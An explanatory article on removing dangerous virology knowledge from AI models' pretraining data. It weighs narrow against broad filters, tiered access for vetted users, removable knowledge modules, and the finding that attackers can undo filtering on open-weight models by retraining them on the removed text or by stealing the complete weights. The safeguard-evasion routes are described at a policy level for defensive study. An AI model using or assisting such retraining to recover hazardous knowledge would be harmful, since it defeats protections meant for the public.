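Security teams exploit flaws in their own software to learn which to fix first, and Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure old systems that get little attention. Anthropic found that when its filter was too aggressive, it did the most damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, which vaccine researchers rely on.

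A narrow filter preserves more of the knowledge that virologists and other legitimate users need, but it may do little to reduce dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's filter removed only a third of the small amount its model had. O'Brien and colleagues had a much larger effect with a word list that deleted one document in twelve. Their tests show that a model can lose a lot of such text without an obvious drop in general ability, but the tests used multiple-choice questions on school and college subjects, which don't measure whether the model lost knowledge a working virologist needs.

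A filtered model can also mislead people. Someone who asks about a removed subject may get a fluent but false answer, like the one about dry lips, and a student may not notice the error. Developers can reduce this risk by training the model to decline such questions, which worked well in models trained with token filtering.

A developer could offer the filtered model to the public and a complete one to vetted users, such as hospitals and security companies. Rathi and Radford suggest this for models that stay on the developer's servers. To make the complete model, the developer could continue training the filtered one on the removed text instead of training a second model from scratch. The protein study suggests this would work. After the team restored the viral data and gave the filtered model and a never-filtered one the same further training, the two performed almost identically.

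Maiwald and colleagues also describe a technique that avoids the extra training. The developer concentrates the sensitive knowledge in a small part of the model during pretraining, then deletes that part from the public version and keeps it in the version for vetted users.

Giving only vetted users access to the complete model has drawbacks. A university hospital can prove what it does more easily than a student, a small clinic or an independent security researcher. Someone also has to decide who qualifies, and a company may refuse people in countries where it can't check their credentials. The complete model also becomes a target for theft, and if its parameters leak, the filtered version no longer protects anyone.

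Because retraining an open-weight model is inexpensive, a hospital that has the removed medical text can restore the knowledge without asking the developer, but so can an attacker with the same text. Filtering an open model therefore protects best against people who can't get the data or don't know how to train a model. For viral proteins, Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. Controlling access to data would be difficult for sequences that are already public, but more realistic for data that laboratories have not yet released.
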